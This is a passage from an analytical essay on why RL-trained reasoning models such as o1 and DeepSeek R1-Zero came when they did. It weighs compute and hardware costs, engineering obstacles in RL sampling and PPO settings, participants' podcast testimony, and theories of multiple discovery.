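| A100, 40 GB | 312 | 1,555 | 320,000 | 220,000 |
| V100 | 125 | 900 | 800,000 | 380,000 |

For the V100, the arithmetic conversion is 101,000 × 989/125 ≈ 800,000. (There is a trap here. The NVIDIA datasheet for the H100 prints 1,979 trillion operations per second, but that speed requires a particular pattern of zeros in the data. Using it would double the result.)

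GPT-3's pretraining used 10,000 V100s for 14.8 days, or 3.55 million V100-hours, according to *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021). R1-Zero's run was equivalent to 11 to 23 percent of that, or two to three days on the same cluster. Even at $3 an hour, the upper end of that range, about 800,000 V100-hours, would have cost $2.4 million.

Counting operations gives a similar answer. Sampling a token takes about two operations per parameter, scoring it with the reference copy takes two more, and training on it takes six. With 37 billion active parameters and at most $2.1 \times 10^{11}$ tokens, the total is at most $7.8 \times 10^{22}$ operations, a quarter of GPT-3's. This leaves out the work of attending to earlier tokens, which grows with the length of the answer.

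Several things could raise the V100 figures. Much of DeepSeek-V3's training used 8-bit numbers, which the H800 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones and which take half as long to read. If R1-Zero ran entirely in 8 bits, both V100 figures double, to between 21 and 45 percent of GPT-3's run. The V100 also has less memory. One 16-bit copy of DeepSeek-V3 takes about 1,340 GB, which would fill 42 of the larger V100s, with 32 GB each, but would fit on 17 H800s, which have 80 GB each according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). When a model is split over more chips, they spend more time waiting for data to travel between them.

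The V100 also supports fewer number formats. The supercomputing centre at Argonne National Laboratory (ALCF, 2021) lists only FP16 for the V100's fast matrix arithmetic, whereas the A100 adds BF16, which covers a much wider range of values and so makes overflow less likely. OpenAI still trained GPT-3 on V100s, though it got only 24.6 trillion operations per second on each, out of a possible 125 trillion.

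These points apply only weakly to the A100, which went on sale in 2020. R1-Zero's run would have taken 320,000 A100-hours, or 13 days on 1,024 A100s. Polu, Han and colleagues had used about 48,000 A100-hours on formal proofs by early 2022. DeepSeek ran a 30-billion-parameter pilot on A100s, and the results were promising enough to justify the full run.

### What GPT-3's budget could have bought

All of this takes the base model for granted, and the base model is by far the larger expense. Pretraining takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to improve it. With $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, the total is

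$$C \approx 6ND.$$

DeepSeek-V3 uses only some of its parameters for each token, so only those count towards $N$. Google reported training PaLM on 780 billion tokens, and Alibaba reported training Qwen2-7B on about 7 trillion.

| Base model | Year | Parameters used per token (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Operations ($10^{23}$) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 | 300 | 3.15 | 1.7 |
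| PaLM | 2022 | 540 | 780 | 25.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2024 | 7.6 | 7,000 | 3.19 | 920 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 2024 | 37 | 14,800 | 32.9 | 400 |

The formula's estimates are close to the published figures available for comparison. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* gives $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ operations for GPT-3. Zhao and colleagues estimate about 250 billion operations per token for DeepSeek-V3, or $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ in all. Their total is 13 percent above the table's figure, probably because they also count attention.

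Pretraining PaLM took about three quarters as many operations as pretraining DeepSeek-V3 did more than two years later. So at least one company could already afford pretraining on nearly that scale in 2022.

Qwen2-7B is more surprising. Its training used almost exactly as many operations as GPT-3's, and Alibaba made Qwen2-Math-7B from it, which reached 22.3 percent on the 2024 AIME after DeepSeek's RL. (The extra mathematics training for Qwen2-Math-7B adds somewhat to the total.) *LaMDA* (2022) reports a similar amount of training compute for its model, $3.55 \times 10^{23}$ operations, and that model solved one GSM8K problem in seven. The three models therefore differed greatly as starting points for RL, despite nearly the same training compute.

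The compute used to train GPT-3 was therefore enough to produce a base model that RL could improve a good deal, if developers used it to train a model 23 times smaller than GPT-3 on 23 times as much text. Developers had enough compute to do this in 2020. But the best-known advice that year, from OpenAI's study of scaling, was to put most extra compute into bigger models, and nobody had 7 trillion tokens of text selected the way Alibaba selected it in 2024.

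Using a big model also made RL itself compute-intensive. Compute per sampled token grows with the number of parameters in use, so generating the same number of tokens would take 4.7 times as much compute with GPT-3 as with DeepSeek-V3, and almost 15 times as much with PaLM. On GPT-3, R1-Zero's training would have taken about 3.8 million V100-hours, slightly more than GPT-3's pretraining. The best-known models of 2020 to 2022 were therefore poorly suited to long RL runs. DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model would have been more practical, at about twice DeepSeek-V3's compute per token.

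### The cost hidden in synthetic text

The figure of $3.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations for Qwen2-7B covers only its own training, not any operations other models used to write or clean synthetic text for it.

Suppose a model with 72 billion parameters generates 100 billion tokens to train a smaller one. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes $1.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations, less than 5 percent of Qwen2-7B's training budget. But if the large model was itself trained on 7 trillion tokens, its training took $3.0 \times 10^{24}$ operations, nearly ten times Qwen2-7B's budget. A company that wanted the large model anyway can treat its training as money already spent. No lab had that option in 2020 because no such model existed.

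Small RL runs from 2025 often also relied on an earlier reasoning model, and their compute totals leave out that model's training. Epoch AI estimates that the RL for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning took under $10^{20}$ operations, less than 0.01 percent of its pretraining compute. But Phi-4-reasoning had first been trained on solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, whose RL took around $10^{23}$ operations, had learned from DeepSeek-R1.

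*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open models, shows how much a model can gain from training on other models' reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter version first trained on about 2.3 million examples, most of them with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 or Alibaba's QwQ-32B. It scored 69.6 percent on the 2024 AIME after that stage and 71.6 percent after further tuning and RL. RL helped more on other tests, including the 2025 exam, but the model already had most of its skill before these later stages. The price of an RL run like this one is therefore a poor guide to what a lab would have had to pay in 2023, with no reasoning model to learn from.

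### Sampling takes most of the time

R1-Zero needed millions of long answers from a model that kept changing, and generating them is slow because each token has to wait for the one before it. For their 32-billion-parameter model, the *Olmo 3* team used 20 machines for sampling and 8 for training, with eight H100s in each. The answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the training machines still spent 75 percent of their time waiting for them. The team puts sampling at about 5 times the compute of training for this model and 14 times for the smaller one. (The 5 looks low. Twenty busy machines against eight that work a quarter of the time comes to 10.)

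The split of hardware between sampling and training has stayed similar. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes runs with up to 8,576 chips for sampling and 1,920 for training. It reports more than 80 million sampled attempts across twelve jobs, compared with 5.3 million answers for R1-Zero.

Memory was the first obstacle to long answers. A model keeps a record of every token so far, the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new one. From GPT-3's published dimensions (96 layers, each storing two vectors of 12,288 numbers at two bytes per number), the cache takes

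$$96 \times 2 \times 12{,}288 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 4.7 \text{ MB per token}.$$

GPT-3's cache for a single answer of 32,768 tokens would have needed 155 GB, or five of the larger V100s, before counting the model. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to 70 KB per token, so the same answer takes 2.3 GB. But multi-query attention, which dates from 2019, would already have cut GPT-3's cache by a factor of 96, to 49 KB per token, by letting all the attention heads in a layer share one set of keys and values. Google used it in PaLM. The developers of GPT-3 had little reason to use it, because their model could read only 2,048 tokens.

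That limit was gone by March 2023, when OpenAI announced a version of GPT-4 that could handle 32,768 tokens. DeepSeek capped R1-Zero's answers at the same length for most of its training run.

Sampling software also improved in 2023, with the release of the open-source program vLLM. It allocates memory for the cache in small blocks as an answer grows, whereas older programs commonly reserved enough for the longest possible answer. More answers therefore fit on a chip at once, and each reading of the model's weights serves all of them. DeepSeek and *Olmo 3* both used vLLM for sampling. A large lab could do without it, as DeepMind did in 2022, though DeepMind was sampling short solutions to grade-school problems. For everyone else, vLLM probably made practical what would otherwise have been a very difficult experiment.

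Uneven answer lengths also waste compute. If a chip starts a batch of answers together and waits for the last to finish, the slots for the shorter ones sit idle. *Olmo 3* reports an average length of 14,628 tokens and a maximum of about 32,000, and calculates that waiting wastes up to 54 percent of the compute. Continuous batching avoids this by starting a new answer whenever one finishes. The *Olmo 3* team's first version was slower than the old method until they added a process that kept the queue full.

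The other big saving comes from overlapping sampling and training. In the simple arrangement, as *INTELLECT-3* (2025) explains, the sampling chips finish a batch and then sit idle until the updated model arrives. In an asynchronous set-up, they carry on with the previous version, so the answers are slightly out of date but no chip has to wait. This cut the average step from 97.0 to 50.8 minutes in *Frontis-MA1* (2026), where a model learned to do machine-learning projects. *Olmo 3* went further and replaced the model's weights while answers were still being generated, which made sampling up to four times as fast without hurting accuracy. Its newer software completed a run in 6 days that had previously taken 15.

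DeepSeek made much less use of asynchronous RL for R1-Zero. It says its framework sampled, scored and trained in turn, and unloaded each model from the chips before the next stage began. Only the automatic checking of answers overlapped with other work. DeepSeek also sped up the longest answers with an extra component that predicts several tokens ahead. Asynchronous RL saves perhaps half the time or more, which matters a great deal to a small team, but it can't have been necessary for the result.

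### When two programs disagree about the same model

Sampling and training usually run on different software, each tuned for its own job. Because the two programs round numbers differently, they can give slightly different probabilities for the same token from the same model. GRPO and PPO both depend on the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when it was sampled. A mismatch between the programs makes this ratio wrong even before training has changed the model.

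This hardly matters for short answers. If the probabilities differ by 0.1 percent per token, always in the same direction, the probability of a whole 100-token answer is off by about 10 percent, but that of a 10,000-token answer is off by a factor of about 22,000. Real errors partly cancel, and most current software corrects token by token instead of over the whole answer, but the problem still grows with length. A team that had tested its software on GSM8K, where answers are short, would not have noticed the problem.

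Lambert, in *Lecture 5*, credits the June 2025 report on the model MiniMax-M1 with making the problem famous. In that model, the cause was low precision in the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities. Computing that layer in 32-bit numbers brought the programs back into agreement. The problem is worse in models like DeepSeek-V3, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts, because a tiny rounding difference can change which experts a token is sent to. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes having the training program reuse the expert choices that the sampling program recorded, and capping any remaining discrepancy. Its runs used only 24 GPUs, so these measures don't require a huge budget.

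R1-Zero succeeded before these fixes became public, so a long run could evidently work without them or with unpublished ones. But a team whose run collapsed for this reason in 2022 would have struggled to find the cause.

### A default that hides a working method

DeepSeek's comparison of PPO and GRPO shows how much one setting can affect an experiment. The company trained DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a model with 16 billion parameters of which 2.4 billion are active, on problems from MATH. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when its $\lambda$ setting was 0.95, the default in most open-source versions of PPO, but came close to GRPO when $\lambda$ was 1.0.

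The setting controls how far back credit for the final reward travels. Let $V_t$ be the value model's prediction of that reward just before token $t$, and $\delta_t$ the change in the prediction once the token is there (at the last token, the true reward minus the last prediction). The advantage of token $t$ in an answer of $T$ tokens is

$$A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} \lambda^k\, \delta_{t+k}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, all the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is simply $R - V_t$, the actual reward minus what the value model expected. With $\lambda = 0.95$, news that comes later counts for less:

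| Tokens until the reward | Weight at $\lambda = 0.95$ | Weight at $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 100% |
| 1,000 | $5 \times 10^{-21}$% | 100% |

At the default setting, the training signal for the early part of a long solution comes mostly from the value model's estimates a few dozen tokens later, and hardly at all from whether the final answer was right. Those estimates are poor for solutions that change course halfway. A team in 2023 could have had a good base model, suitable problems and a correct reward, run standard PPO, and concluded that RL doesn't do much for reasoning, when changing that one setting would have fixed the problem.

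Open-Reasoner-Zero, a later project from February 2025, supports this reading. Lambert recounts that it trained a base model with ordinary PPO and simple rewards. It also set $\lambda$ to 1.

PPO also usually subtracts a small penalty at every token for drifting from the reference model. These penalties add up over the answer, and DeepSeek suspects that this discourages long reasoning. For the first RL stage of R1, DeepSeek set GRPO's clipping limit, $\varepsilon$, to 10, fifty times the customary 0.2. It reported that a low value cuts off learning from many tokens, while a high one can make training unstable.

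I don't know of any published attempt from before o1 that failed for one of these reasons alone, and DeepSeek tested $\lambda$ on only one model and one set of problems. But some earlier attempts may have failed this way, so every negative result from that period is weaker evidence.

### What the reasoning step was worth in pretraining compute

If engineering and RL had never come together, bigger pretraining runs might eventually have reached the same scores. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how much bigger they would have had to be. For OpenAI's GPT models, it fitted an S-shaped curve $f$ that predicts a benchmark score from pretraining compute. It then took the score $s$ of a reasoning model such as o1, read off the compute at which the curve reaches that score, and divided by the compute $C$ of the model's presumed base, GPT-4o:

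$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{f^{-1}(s)}{C}.$$

On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, o1 came out at about 9. The results for the hardest MATH problems and a mock AIME were also on the order of 10. Epoch AI got a similar central figure by comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with estimates ranging from 1 to 100.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows roughly fourfold a year, a pace at which a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. Relying on scale alone might therefore have delayed o1's scores by a year and a half or more. Across the full range of 1 to 100 times as much compute, the delay runs from zero to more than three years.

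Epoch AI acknowledges that the estimate is uncertain. OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 started from GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may differ from its predecessor in more than reasoning training. Few models are available for fitting the curve, some of their scores may reflect contamination, and the curve ignores other improvements in pretraining, which could make the gain look too small. Where an S-shaped curve flattens near the top, a difference of one or two benchmark points can also change the estimate a lot.

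The gain also comes from both better training and longer answers. With extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens as without it, and Epoch AI attributes roughly half of the gain to this extra length. The gain varies by task, with about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI compared showing essentially no improvement from reasoning.

The factor of ten measures what reasoning training added to a model as good as GPT-4o, so it can't be applied to earlier models either. The same training would have had far fewer correct solutions to reinforce in GPT-3, so a lab in 2020 couldn't have counted on a gain equivalent to a tenfold increase in its pretraining budget.

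## How participants and historians explain the timing

Suitable chips were on sale by 2020 and several companies could have paid for a long RL run, so part of the explanation must be what researchers believed and chose to work on. Some of them have since discussed this at length, mostly on podcasts and mostly after o1 had succeeded. They agree that the idea was old, but disagree about how much of the delay was due to inadequate base models and how much to a lack of serious interest in the idea.

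### What Noam Brown expected

Noam Brown's account is especially useful because he helped develop o1 at OpenAI and recorded his expectations before the result was public. He worked on game-playing AI before language models. In 2015, his team at Carnegie Mellon University lost an 80,000-hand poker match against four professionals. In *RL for LLMs*, Brown (2026) recalls that the annual contest between poker programs had become a competition of scale, and stresses how much planning during play helped. He has said that in poker, Diplomacy and the card game Hanabi, thinking before acting helped as much as making the model 1,000 to 100,000 times bigger.

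In February 2023, Brown still worked at Meta. Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023) quotes him as saying that language-model developers put ever more computation into training while the amount used for each answer stayed fixed. He called how to use extra computation when answering "a big open question" and expected "huge, huge gains" from a general method. The methods he knew from poker and Go worked only in their own domains.

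By then, two groups, Zelikman et al. and Uesato et al., had trained models on their own correct chains of thought. Brown was looking for exactly this kind of method but thought that nobody had found it. He may not have known these papers, or he may have known them and not seen an answer there, since neither had shown that a model keeps improving as it thinks for longer.

In March 2025, TechCrunch reported that Brown had said on a panel at Nvidia's GTC conference that certain kinds of reasoning AI could have arrived 20 years earlier if researchers had known the right approach. TechCrunch later corrected its article to explain that he meant his earlier game-playing programs, not models such as o1. The remark was easy to misread because, according to Conference Intel's *Advancing AI Reasoning*, the discussion moved from poker and Diplomacy to open-ended problems.

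The corrected claim is plausible for poker. A poker program can learn without text by playing against itself, and the rules determine who won each hand. But RL can improve a model on English word problems only if the model already gets some of them right.

Brown made a more modest claim about language models in Latent Space's June 2025 podcast *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He said that a pretrained model needs a certain level of ability before extra thinking helps, just as a pigeon wouldn't get better at chess by thinking about it for a thousand years. He thought reasoning models could have come earlier, but that the same approach would have barely improved GPT-2. He acknowledged that he had not measured where the ability threshold lies.

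The podcast's hosts went further, writing in their notes that reasoning models could only have come after GPT-4, though they added that nobody had tested this. Brown didn't make that claim, and he disagreed when one host suggested that smarter base models and better data might be the full explanation.

The tests on old models support Brown's account more than the hosts'. RL did help GPT-2, but only after fine-tuning on problems that much newer models had probably written, so Brown is very likely right about what was possible with the text available in 2019. Uesato and colleagues' model, which predates GPT-4's release, improved a good deal on easy problems.

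### Two years of searching at OpenAI

Over a meal in late 2021, Brown told Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that AI with general human-level ability was a long way off, because language models lacked a general way to reason and finding one would take years. Sutskever agreed that they needed one but thought finding it might not be that hard. Brown now says he overestimated the difficulty. He later learned that Sutskever and others at OpenAI had already been working on RL for this purpose, with some success.

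One of the podcast's hosts repeated a rumour that this early project was codenamed GPT-Zero. The hosts date the project to 2021, after GPT-3, and describe the rumour as unconfirmed. Brown didn't confirm it either, but he objected when the host implied that Sutskever's attempt had failed. In his view, the attempt produced tools and results that later work built on.

If the rumour is roughly right, a capable and well-funded team tried RL on a model of GPT-3's generation and didn't reach anything like o1. That would be good evidence that the base model was the obstacle. But nobody has published which model the team used, what problems it trained on or how long the team kept trying, and a short run on the wrong problems would have failed even with a good model.

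More is public about the years after that. Hunter Lightman, first author of OpenAI's 2023 study of process reward models, joined the company in 2022 to work on mathematics. TechCrunch, in an August 2025 article, named his team as MathGen and traced OpenAI's reasoning models back to it. (The team outlived o1. Alexander Wei, who worked on OpenAI's model for the International Mathematical Olympiad, told Scientific American that he belonged to it.)

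In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, a podcast recorded soon after o1's release, Lightman says he was not confident at the start. His group had built several systems specifically for mathematics. After "a bunch of fixes and changes", a model trained with the new method outscored all of them. When he read its chains of thought, he saw it get stuck, detect that something was wrong and look for another approach. He had doubted that a model that predicts one token at a time would ever do this.

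Brown remembers the same moment slightly differently. The researchers had long discussed how to make a model backtrack and correct itself. They eventually tried letting it think for longer as a baseline, and the behaviour appeared almost by itself. DeepSeek had a similar experience when it dropped process rewards and tree search and simply checked the answer. Both teams seem to have lost time because they expected the solution to be more complicated.

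The simple version might still have failed at the first attempt. Brown says that a lot of the earlier research didn't work out, and Lightman says that much of the difficulty at OpenAI is engineering, such as running new algorithms on new systems at a scale nobody has tried. His "fixes and changes" could include anything from fixing minor bugs to changing settings that make a sound method look useless.

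The evidence convinced Brown in October or November 2023. That divides the 32 months between the chain-of-thought paper and o1 into about 21 months of searching and 11 months of scaling up and preparing a release. GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's system card. OpenAI therefore had its best base model for more than a year of the search, so waiting for GPT-4 cannot explain the whole interval. A faster successor may have helped, since Brown notes that quick models make it easier to repeat experiments.

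### Arguments over what the results meant

OpenAI's researchers also disagreed about their goals. By Brown's account, many of those working on RL expected to run out of training text before computing power, so they wanted RL to get more out of the text they had, not to make models think for longer. A team with that goal would judge an experiment by how little data it needed, and might ignore answers that grew longer.

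Even when the first good results came in, some people doubted that they were important or would extend beyond a few tasks. OpenAI was smaller in 2023 and short of computing power, and most of its resources went into scaling up pretraining. Resources for reasoning had to come from other projects, which made some people unhappy. According to TechCrunch's article on MathGen, researchers likewise had to show results before management would give them more staff and chips.

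R1-Zero's main training run later cost very little by the standards of a company like OpenAI. The dispute makes more sense if most of the expense was outside such a run, including failed attempts, large-scale sampling and the time of researchers who could have been working on the next GPT. It also makes more sense if OpenAI's method cost much more than DeepSeek's, but OpenAI has never published the cost.

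One of Brown's stories suggests that even people who had seen the results could misjudge them. A researcher who thought OpenAI was making too much of the discovery left for a rival before OpenAI announced o1. The researcher reconsidered only after o1 came out, when colleagues at the new company were alarmed and redirected their whole research programme.

The story is second-hand, and Brown has an interest in telling it. If it is accurate, the rival changed its research programme so quickly that it must already have had the people and models it needed, and lacked only a reason to put them on this problem.

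In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, says that OpenAI had worked on reasoning for years, but Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic caught up within months. He explains that a new technique can often draw on an overhang of computing power, data and known efficiency gains that nobody has yet applied to it. This overhang would also account for the quick progress from the early version of o1 in September 2024 to its successor o3 in April 2025.

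An overhang builds up before anyone uses it, so McGrew's explanation implies that a first success was possible somewhat earlier. We can't infer from it how much earlier, because the quick followers had base models from 2024.

Progress may also have looked more sudden than it was. Web Directions' *IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* summarises an interview with Ashvin Nair, a former OpenAI researcher, who contrasts the small, steady improvements inside the big labs with the leaps that outsiders see. Brown likewise remembers the signs improving gradually. On this account, the breakthrough is dated to September 2024 partly because that is when OpenAI chose to show its work.

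### Why RL had lost its appeal

Brown recalls that from about 2015 to 2019, after DeepMind's programs learned to play Atari games and Go, everyone in AI research wanted to work on RL. Many researchers saw learning from human examples as a kind of impurity, and AlphaZero, which learned board games without any, strengthened that view. Brown thinks this is partly why so few people noticed the promise of training on huge amounts of human text.

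After GPT-3 succeeded without reinforcement learning (RL), many researchers lost faith in RL. In his newsletter, Interconnects, Lambert drew up a timeline for a conversation with the AI researcher Finbarr Timbers. It shows a slowdown in RL after the major game-playing projects, then a revival after ChatGPT, when RL was used mainly to fit models' answers to people's preferences. His 2023 entry still includes "doubt of RL", and his 2024 entry begins with o1.

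Research trends twice worked against combining RL with models trained on human text. While RL was popular, its leading researchers preferred not to use human data. By the time models trained on human text became popular, many of the people who knew how to run large RL experiments had moved on. Ilge Akkaya, another member of the o1 team, had joined OpenAI to work on robots because she expected them to be the way to general AI.

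Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, offers a more technical reason in his 2025 essay *The Second Half*. He argues that RL researchers concentrated on algorithms, and to a lesser extent on the environments in which a program acts, and took too little interest in priors, the knowledge a program starts with. Pretraining on language turned out to supply that knowledge. RL then began to work across many different tasks with one recipe, an idea Yao says most researchers would have laughed at a year earlier.

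In 2016 OpenAI launched Universe, a collection of video games and web tasks meant for training general agents by RL, and the project failed. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman thinks the idea was right but came about ten years too soon, according to TeamDay's *John Schulman*. The agents had not been trained on text, so they had to learn what a button was by clicking at random.

Jason Wei, first author of the chain-of-thought paper, describes the same requirement in practical terms. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, he explains that imitation helps a model succeed at least occasionally, after which it does better to learn from its own attempts. Qu's experiments with small models suggest the same.

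*The Second Half* is persuasive about why RL failed in 2016, but it explains the date of o1 less well. GPT-3 already had a great deal of general knowledge in 2020, so the argument explains the delay until 2024 only if GPT-3's knowledge of mathematics was too thin for RL to build on. Evidence from released models supports this for competition problems but contradicts it for grade-school ones.

Lambert attributes the timing to base models that were good enough, more stable training tools and clean rewards. Clean rewards are the weakest explanation of the timing, since researchers had them by 2020. Lambert's account of the name shows how little about the reward needed to be new. He was on the team that coined "RL with verifiable rewards", and the team first planned to call it "RL with ground truth rewards". They changed the name because a program can also check things that have no single correct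 answer.

### What a small team could have done with hindsight

Schulman, who also created PPO, thinks that in 2018 or 2019 a few people with full hindsight could have built something at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. As an illustration, he mentions nanoGPT, a compact training program that one person wrote and that runs on a single machine.

A rough calculation shows what he must be leaving aside. On V100s, OpenAI got about 24.6 trillion operations per second from each chip, so a machine with eight of them manages about $2 \times 10^{14}$. GPT-3's pretraining took $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ operations:

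$$\frac{3.14 \times 10^{23}}{2 \times 10^{14}} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{9} \text{ seconds} \approx 50 \text{ years}.$$

Even if hindsight made training ten times as efficient, one machine would need five years. Sixty machines could finish in about a month, for roughly $1 million at $3 per chip-hour. A hobbyist could not afford that, but a company in 2019 easily could. Schulman's claim therefore looks reasonable if it is about the number of people.

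TeamDay goes too far in concluding from his remarks that the barrier was insight rather than resources. The small team would need to know which text to collect, how to clean it and what sort of answers to train on, and later developers often used existing models for all three. Even if hindsight gave the team the method, it would still lack the training data that other models had to write.

Schulman was also talking about a chatbot. GPT-3.5 could solve many grade-school problems step by step, so his claim is relevant to the first of the two gains, but not to whether anyone could have built o1 in 2019.

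### Who deserves credit for written steps

Some accounts of step-by-step prompting also argue about who deserves credit for it. Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue* credits the players and early users of July 2020 with finding it first, and says the volunteer research group EleutherAI and several academic teams have since "rediscovered" it (the quotation marks are Gwern's). He sees the later papers as repeating something already known, because he had described the trick on his GPT-3 page and people who followed the model closely had discussed it widely.

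Alex Reisner, a staff writer at *The Atlantic*, brought this story to a wider public in 2026 with an article that Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists as "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning". Lara Translate's summary of the article, *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, describes the players as among the first people to see a chain of thought in action. It contrasts this humble beginning with the way large companies now advertise models that "think".

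The headline is overstated. The players found a prompt that sometimes helped GPT-3 with arithmetic, but they did not train anything. Reasoning models' long, self-correcting chains of thought come from reinforcement learning, which has a separate history.

Gwern's narrower claim is harder to dismiss. In a 1967 essay on the history of sociological theory, the sociologist Robert Merton drew distinctions that are useful here. A later finding may be a true rediscovery, with the same substance as the earlier one. The earlier version may be only an anticipation, which overlaps with the later one but does not draw the same conclusions. Or it may be a vague foreshadowing that looks significant only to someone who already knows what came next. Merton warned against historians who look for such foreshadowings in order to deny that anything is ever new.

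The dialogues of 2020 are much more than a vague foreshadowing, because players knew that the steps made the difference and told others how to use them. They didn't know how often this worked, on which problems, or with what size of model. Wei and colleagues answered all three questions. Ling and colleagues' written explanations from 2017 fit Merton's middle category, since the team drew no conclusion about what a user could get from a prompt alone.

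The dispute matters for the timing because each side counts a different event as the discovery. Someone first saw the effect about a month after the beta opened, and the first convincing measurement came 19 months after the opening. Researchers were slow to hear about the effect from people outside their profession, and then to test it.

### Were the discoveries in the air?

Scientists often make the same discovery independently at about the same time. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 examples, including calculus and the telephone. They argued that an invention combines existing elements, as a steamboat combines a boat and a steam engine, so someone will make it once those elements exist and enough capable people are at work. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), Robert Merton argued that multiple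 discovery was the normal pattern, and that many apparent exceptions arose because other researchers stopped when they heard that someone had already made the discovery.

Step-by-step prompting fits the theory well. The last thing it needed was GPT-3, and within 20 months of the model's beta, four versions had appeared: the players' dialogues, Reynolds and McDonell's prompt, Nye and colleagues' scratchpads, and the chain-of-thought paper. These were not wholly independent, since Bosma worked on both the scratchpads and the chain-of-thought paper, and some of the researchers probably knew what users had found. Still, four versions in so short a time suggest that the first gain would have arrived in 2021 or 2022 even if any one group had not worked on it.

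RL on chains of thought fits Merton's account of independent discovery less well. Polu and Sutskever, Zelikman and colleagues, and Uesato and colleagues found versions of the method between 2020 and 2022, but none of these led to a rush of similar work. The rush came in early 2025, after o1's release, so DeepSeek's and Moonshot's successes don't count as independent in his sense.

If everything needed was in place by late 2023, then by Ogburn and Thomas's reasoning some other laboratory should have been close behind OpenAI. Brown's story about the rival that changed its whole programme suggests that at least one was not. But others may have been closer than they seemed and been overtaken by o1, as Merton would have predicted. DeepSeek, for example, had been labelling reasoning steps automatically since 2023. Nobody outside these companies can tell how close they were.

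A more general weakness of the theory is that it treats an element as either present or absent, whereas base models improve gradually. A base model too weak to support the later reasoning gains may still have been strong enough for RL to produce smaller ones, and in 2022 RL had already improved results on GSM8K.

### A lottery of hardware and software

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker proposed another explanation for why ideas are neglected. An idea may win out over a better one because it suits the hardware and software researchers already have. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers worked out how to train them decades before their success in 2012, which depended on graphics chips originally designed for video games.

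Hardware and software do not explain the timing of the first gain, because a prompt with worked steps needs the same chips and software as a prompt without them. The scarce resource was access to GPT-3, which was limited to people OpenAI had admitted to its beta and people who paid for a text-adventure game that used the model.

Hooker's idea applies better to RL. Pretraining suits modern chips almost perfectly, but RL depends on slow sampling, and there was little good software for sampling before 2023. Anyone choosing between the two would have found that pretraining gave quicker and more predictable results.

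Yet the chips of the time could have handled RL on chains of thought. The ideas that lost out in Hooker's account were typically hopeless on the hardware available, whereas this one was only inconvenient. Inconvenience is enough to discourage a small academic group, but it should not have stopped OpenAI or Google.

Developers outside the labs also took a more convenient approach. Brown recalls that, before reasoning models, they put a lot of work into systems that called ordinary models such as GPT-4o many times and combined the results, which required no training or access to the model's parameters. Once reasoning models arrived, asking one of them a single question often worked better than using these systems.

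### Who tells the story, and why

Almost all of this testimony comes from people with something to gain. Brown credited the leaders of OpenAI, his employer, with persisting despite early setbacks, on a podcast run by Sequoia Capital, an OpenAI investor. The claim that RL needs a powerful base model first benefits the companies that own the most powerful ones. DeepSeek benefits instead from an emphasis on a simple method and low cost.

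The other narrators have preferences too. Brown built his career on programs that think before they act, and his 2026 lecture goes from poker and Go to prompted chains of thought, majority voting and o1. Its slides leave out the earlier RL experiments on word problems. Lambert helped name the method whose rise he explains. Gwern was an early enthusiast for GPT-3, and the discovery he defends came from the circle of users he belonged to. Reisner's account, in which gamers beat the engineers, fits his other work. He describes himself as a tech investigator, has reported on companies' use of pirated books, and has written an article entitled "Generative AI Is an Engineering Disaster".

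The accounts may still be true. The most trustworthy statements are those unflattering to the speaker. Brown says that he misjudged how hard the problem was, Lightman that he lacked conviction, and Akkaya that she has been wrong several times about the path to general AI. Brown also says that reasoning models could have come earlier, which implies that his own company was slower than it might have been.

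The witnesses' omissions are a bigger problem than their exaggerations. OpenAI's staff cannot discuss the details of unpublished work, so they describe the failed experiments of 2021 to 2023 only as "setbacks". Brown says that when he joined, he read internal documents from 2022, 2021 and earlier in which Sutskever set out where the research was heading and what it needed. With those documents and the logs of the failed runs, historians could answer many of the questions the interviews leave open.

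Professional historians have written little on the subject. *The Scaling Era* (2025), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel with Gavin Leech, is an oral history based on interviews, so it shares the strengths and weaknesses of the podcasts. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) is a reporter's history of OpenAI, mainly concerned with power, labour and the resources the industry consumes. Neither book is meant to test whether the reasoning gains could have come sooner. Computer scientists have written many surveys of reasoning methods, but these usually sort papers by technique and don't explain why nobody wrote them earlier.

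### Late by whose expectations?

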